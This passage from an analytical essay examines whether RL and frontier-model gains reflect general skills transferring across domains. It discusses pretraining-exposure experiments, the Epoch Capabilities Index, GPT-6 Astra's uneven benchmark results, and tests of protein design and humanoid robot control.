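If RL mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, those abilities could still include general skills as well as stored patterns, so the coverage view would not necessarily be right. But RL on mathematics would then improve performance in other fields only as far as pretraining had prepared the model for them, which is a serious limit in a domain the pretraining data barely covered.

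### How much exposure a domain needs

RL has nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much a model must already know about a domain before RL can help in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on made-up arithmetic problems, so they controlled everything the models saw. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

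In pretraining, the models saw one setting in problems with up to 20 operations. They saw a second setting only in problems with two operations, and the researchers varied how common those problems were. The models then practised both settings equally in RL. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder problems in it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

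This is a stricter limit than a lack of transfer. Half of the RL problems were in the second setting, but this direct practice didn't help a model that had almost no prior experience of it. However, a few very simple examples were enough to prepare a model for much harder problems, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extend a model to a niche field.

Applying the 1% figure to frontier models is risky. The pretraining data totaled 10 billion tokens, so 1% was about 100 million. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion, far more than exists on most specialized subjects. RL will fail in nearly every niche field if the share matters, but many of these fields already have enough data if the absolute amount matters. The experiment varied only the share, so it can't show which one matters. The small models were also trained only on these problems, whereas a frontier model's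 training data would include other text about zoos even if it contained no problems about them.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile Yue's results with the replies. They pretrained models on problems with two to ten operations. RL on problems in that range then raised pass@1 on them but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points, counting only solutions with both correct steps and a correct answer. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for the models to learn from. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new ability because they tested mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well.

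A developer can also prepare a model for RL with *mid-training*, a stage in which the model continues training to predict text, but on a narrower selection close to the RL tasks. For the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. This helps explain why similar RL affects models so differently.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) trained a somewhat larger model, with 35 billion weights, to predict how a computer responds to an agent's actions. The RL stage used only terminal sessions, in which an agent types commands. The model's score on these sessions rose from 32.8 to 47.0.

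The model also improved in three kinds of environment that were not in its RL training. Its score rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to external tools, giving transfer ratios of about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.35. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. Terminals and tool calls use different formats, so the model can't simply have learned one format.

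However, the gains appeared within the first 10 steps of RL, and the model had no earlier training on this kind of prediction, so some of the improvement probably came from the model learning what the task was. All four environments also involve software, so the result doesn't show that the skill would transfer to law or medicine.

Hu and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models transfer better, but they compared only a few pairs of models, and no model had more than 32 billion weights. In one pair, the smaller model was based on Llama and the larger on Qwen, so size was not the only difference.

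### When two tests of transfer disagree

Researchers often use a single out-of-distribution test to judge how well a model generalizes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does well on one such test also does well on others. They used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They trained models from two open families on up to 128 examples from one dataset and repeatedly tested them on seven other datasets during training.

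Scores on any two tests will tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each outside score from the model's score on the kind of data it had trained on, and kept the difference:

e = s − f(s_in).

Here s is the outside score, s_in is the score on familiar data, and f predicts the outside score from s_in. If models that score 80% on familiar data usually score 60% on a certain outside test, one of those models that scores 65% on it has an e of 5 points. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the values of e for each pair of outside tests. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than expected on one test tends to do so on the other.

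Scores on the same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on a similar dataset but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with misleadingly similar wording, where guessing would score 50%.

The study covers one task and models with at most 32 billion weights. It also compares points within a single training run, and much of the variation between them may be noise. The largest OPT model beat the smaller ones on most of the tests, so the study doesn't rule out that better models do better on nearly every test. The study still gives good reason to distrust claims about transfer that rest on one test. For Hu's Llama model, MedQA alone would suggest that mathematics training transfers very well, while MBPP alone would suggest that it does serious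 harm.

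## Whether frontier models improve across domains together

Only a handful of companies could test transfer by leaving a domain out of a frontier model's training, so everyone else has to compare the finished models' scores in different fields. If general skills drive progress, those scores should rise together, and on the whole they do. But they would also rise together if companies had invested in improving their models in each field separately.

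### One number for many benchmarks

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this analysis to AI, using 39 models instead of people and 14 benchmarks instead of mental tests. Krakauer stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to having many of them, so a model could excel at many tasks and still not be general in this sense.

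The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes each model with a single number, C. The model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these numbers jointly from all the scores it has, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. On a benchmark with D = 164 and a = 0.2, a model at 162 should score about 40% and a model at 166 about 60%. If skills in different fields varied independently, such predictions would often be far off. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they matched the real scores very well across 39 benchmarks.

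The same post describes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible (the first component), then a second that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive, on benchmarks ranging from science exams to computer-aided design. The second captured barely more variance than it would in random data, and the rest looked like noise. Many models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks seem more alike than they are.

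Epoch AI's simpler comparison of how different benchmarks rank the same models suggests the same. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics test, for example, predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

### Rising together without transfer

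Suppose that skills are completely separate, so training in one field never helps in another, but that companies pay for ten points of progress a year in every field. Individual models differ from this trend with a standard deviation of 8 points, independently in each field. Over four years the trend rises by 40 points, and the variance of an even rise of 40 points is 40²/12. Among models released evenly over those years, the correlation between any two fields would be

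(40²/12) / (40²/12 + 8²) ≈ 0.68.

These invented numbers give the same correlation as real benchmarks from different categories, even though they involve no transfer. Among models released within six months of one another, the correlation would be only about 0.03. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Comparing only models of the same age would help but wouldn't be enough. A company with more chips and staff can put more resources into every field at once than its rivals can. Larger models also learn more from rare examples, so a larger model can improve in every field by learning more from that field's own data.

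Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

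The choice of benchmarks makes the two even harder to tell apart. Epoch AI looks for economically valuable and widely used benchmarks, which developers also have the most reason to train for. A strong common factor among them doesn't guarantee equally good performance elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for employees.

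The weak second component gives high weights to tests of operating a computer and negative weights to tests of understanding video and of the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which the post counts as slight evidence for the contingent world. When all the weights in the first component are positive, the second must have some negative ones, so the negative weight on mathematics means that Claude was worse at it than its overall level would predict, not that Claude was bad at it.

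### GPT-6 Astra on two indices

Whether a new frontier model appears to improve across domains can depend heavily on the choice of tests, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the invented games of ARC-AGI-3. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also led the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. But the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index. According to the launch-day text Willison quotes, this was level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

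The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science exam that the best models had almost mastered, from the index and added two tests of professional work with long documents and large collections of files. Astra now led Sol by four points. Another revision soon followed, with harder command-line tasks and a test of business workflows. Astra and Fable 5.1 now both scored 53, and Sol scored 47. In less than a week, changes to the tests had increased Astra's lead over Sol from zero to six points. Artificial Analysis said it had already planned many of the changes for its next major version.

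Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on the command-line tasks, which make up 10% of the index and so contribute about 1.9 of those six points. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured each model's "hallucination rate", or how often it guesses when it lacks the answer, at 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Avoiding such guesses has a weight of 5%, which adds about two more points if the index subtracts the rate from 100. Two measures with 15% of the weight would then account for about two thirds of the gain. On a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did worse than Sol, perhaps because it stopped sooner, after an average of 24 turns compared with 45 for Sol.

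OpenAI's published scores are just as uneven. The last column of this table shows how much the odds of success, p/(1 − p), increased, which makes it fairer to compare tests near their ceiling with tests that have more room to improve.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
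| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.1 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

Small differences in such figures are not very reliable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several of these figures after publication, in some cases to Astra's advantage and Anthropic's disadvantage. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that measurement noise makes it unclear when rankings reflect real differences in ability.

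A single number describes Astra's improvement badly, and noise can't explain the whole pattern. On a steep benchmark, a small rise in C can produce a huge rise in score, so a gain of four ECI points might account for the leap on ARC-AGI-3. But Astra's LifeSciBench score rose by only 0.4 percentage points with the same gain. At that rate, a model would need more than 400 further ECI points to reach 90%, whereas only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

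Lee's breakdown by field supports this. Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 170, but only as well on software engineering benchmarks as one with an ECI of 164. Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering. The six-point gap between Astra's scores is larger than its overall lead over Sol. OpenAI's model is still stronger in mathematics and Anthropic's in software, much as in the older data. This pattern is consistent with models doing best in the areas their companies train them for.

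The scientific tests are more ambiguous. Astra improved greatly at scientific work on the command line and hardly at all on LifeSciBench or MedChemBench. Its gains seem to depend more on the way of working than on the subject, as the general-skill view predicts. However, OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", and may have trained Astra on many command-line tasks. Astra also gained very little on DeepSWE, so whatever improved didn't help equally with all long technical work.

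### Designing proteins

Evidence from fields that seem remote from text would make a stronger case for transfer. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and one that sticks to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug.

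The main experiment used GPT-6.2 to design small proteins for five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains that for one target, the model first proposed how the new protein and the target might interact, then wrote programs to search for shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, but a fair comparison would need the same targets and selection process.

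The hits were also unevenly spread across targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

The 10.9% success rate is for the whole process, because the specialized models did part of the work. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, researchers could give the same specialized models shapes from a crude program and see how many of those designs bind. In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models wrote sequences themselves. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 designs (70%) bound. That rate is much higher, but redesigning part of a protein that already binds is easier than designing a binder from scratch.

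Proteins are also closer to text than they seem. Biologists write amino-acid sequences as strings of letters, and public databases contain hundreds of millions of them. Some of the targets, such as PD-L1 and VEGF-A, already have well-known drugs, so much has been written about what binds to them. OpenAI also trained an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins, and says it enriched the training examples with information on evolution and function.

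As oaoage notes, OpenAI warned that memorization may have affected some of its computer-based protein benchmarks. A model described as "general-purpose" may still have trained on a lot of protein data. The new designs show that GPT-6.2 can apply what it knows about proteins to new instances, but they would count as transfer only if most of the skill came from training on data other than proteins.

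### Controlling a humanoid

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had to repeat the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

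Language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with speeding up progress, and ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On tasks that need precision, the leading system made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months.

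In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) links the first GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots to a jump in its spatial reasoning. OpenAI had shown Astra building 3D models of a house and a car transmission. An OpenAI employee then gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is probably the best case for transfer in the Astra release, because the model improved at 3D design, invented grid games and robot control at about the same time, and all three require tracking where things are and how they move.

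The coverage view can explain this too. A model that controls a robot by writing code is using a skill it has practised extensively, and the web contains robot manuals, control software and simulators. The scenes in Artificial Analysis' test were new, but the G1 is a commercial product that people already write programs for. The test also measures what each model learned during practice together with what it already knew, so it is closer to a test of adaptation than of transfer alone.

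The models' weaknesses fit this view fairly well. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four frontier models, including the first Astra, beat specialized controllers at following instructions and understanding spatial relationships. All four lost to a specialized controller at opening doors, pouring and similar tasks. In one case, a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until it got a hint to use the handles. People seldom write down how they pick up a pot, although they often write about pots and give written instructions.

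Whether OpenAI trained these models on robots matters a great deal, and there is slight evidence that it didn't train the first Astra on them. The announcement of that model lists dozens of benchmarks, none of them for robotics. Companies usually advertise what they have worked on, so robot control may well have been a side effect. The evidence is weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after Astra's painting had attracted wide attention, when OpenAI had good reason to add robot tasks. OpenAI also employs robotics staff.

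### Making these cases informative

The easiest remedy would be for companies to disclose, for each field they advertise, how much data from that field they used in pretraining and post-training, and when they began building RL tasks for it. An outside auditor could check this without publishing the data. If an audit found that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra was trained on robot tasks in post-training, and that both were trained on about the same amount of text about robots, Astra's improvement would be good evidence of transfer, or at least of a larger model making better use of the same material.

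Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. Epoch AI says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, and because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention than the rest. Testers could avoid the second problem by choosing, say, 20 obscure tasks in advance and publishing every result. They would also have to test old and new models before any developer had heard of the tasks.

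A company could test this more directly by withholding a domain from every stage of training. Suppose it trained an old and a new model twice each, once with protein data and once without. If the old and new models scored 10% and 50% on protein design with protein data, and 5% and 25% without it, the gains would be 40 points and 20 points. About half of the improvement would have happened without any data from the field, because of other training, greater size or both. The company could separate those two causes by changing only the other training data while keeping size and computation the same.

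Doing this at full scale would be extremely expensive, but a company could use smaller models built by the same methods. Filtering would be the hardest part, because chemistry textbooks discuss proteins and ordinary filters miss reworded material. The company could check the filter by asking the filtered models basic questions about proteins, and would know it had failed if they could name the twenty amino acids.
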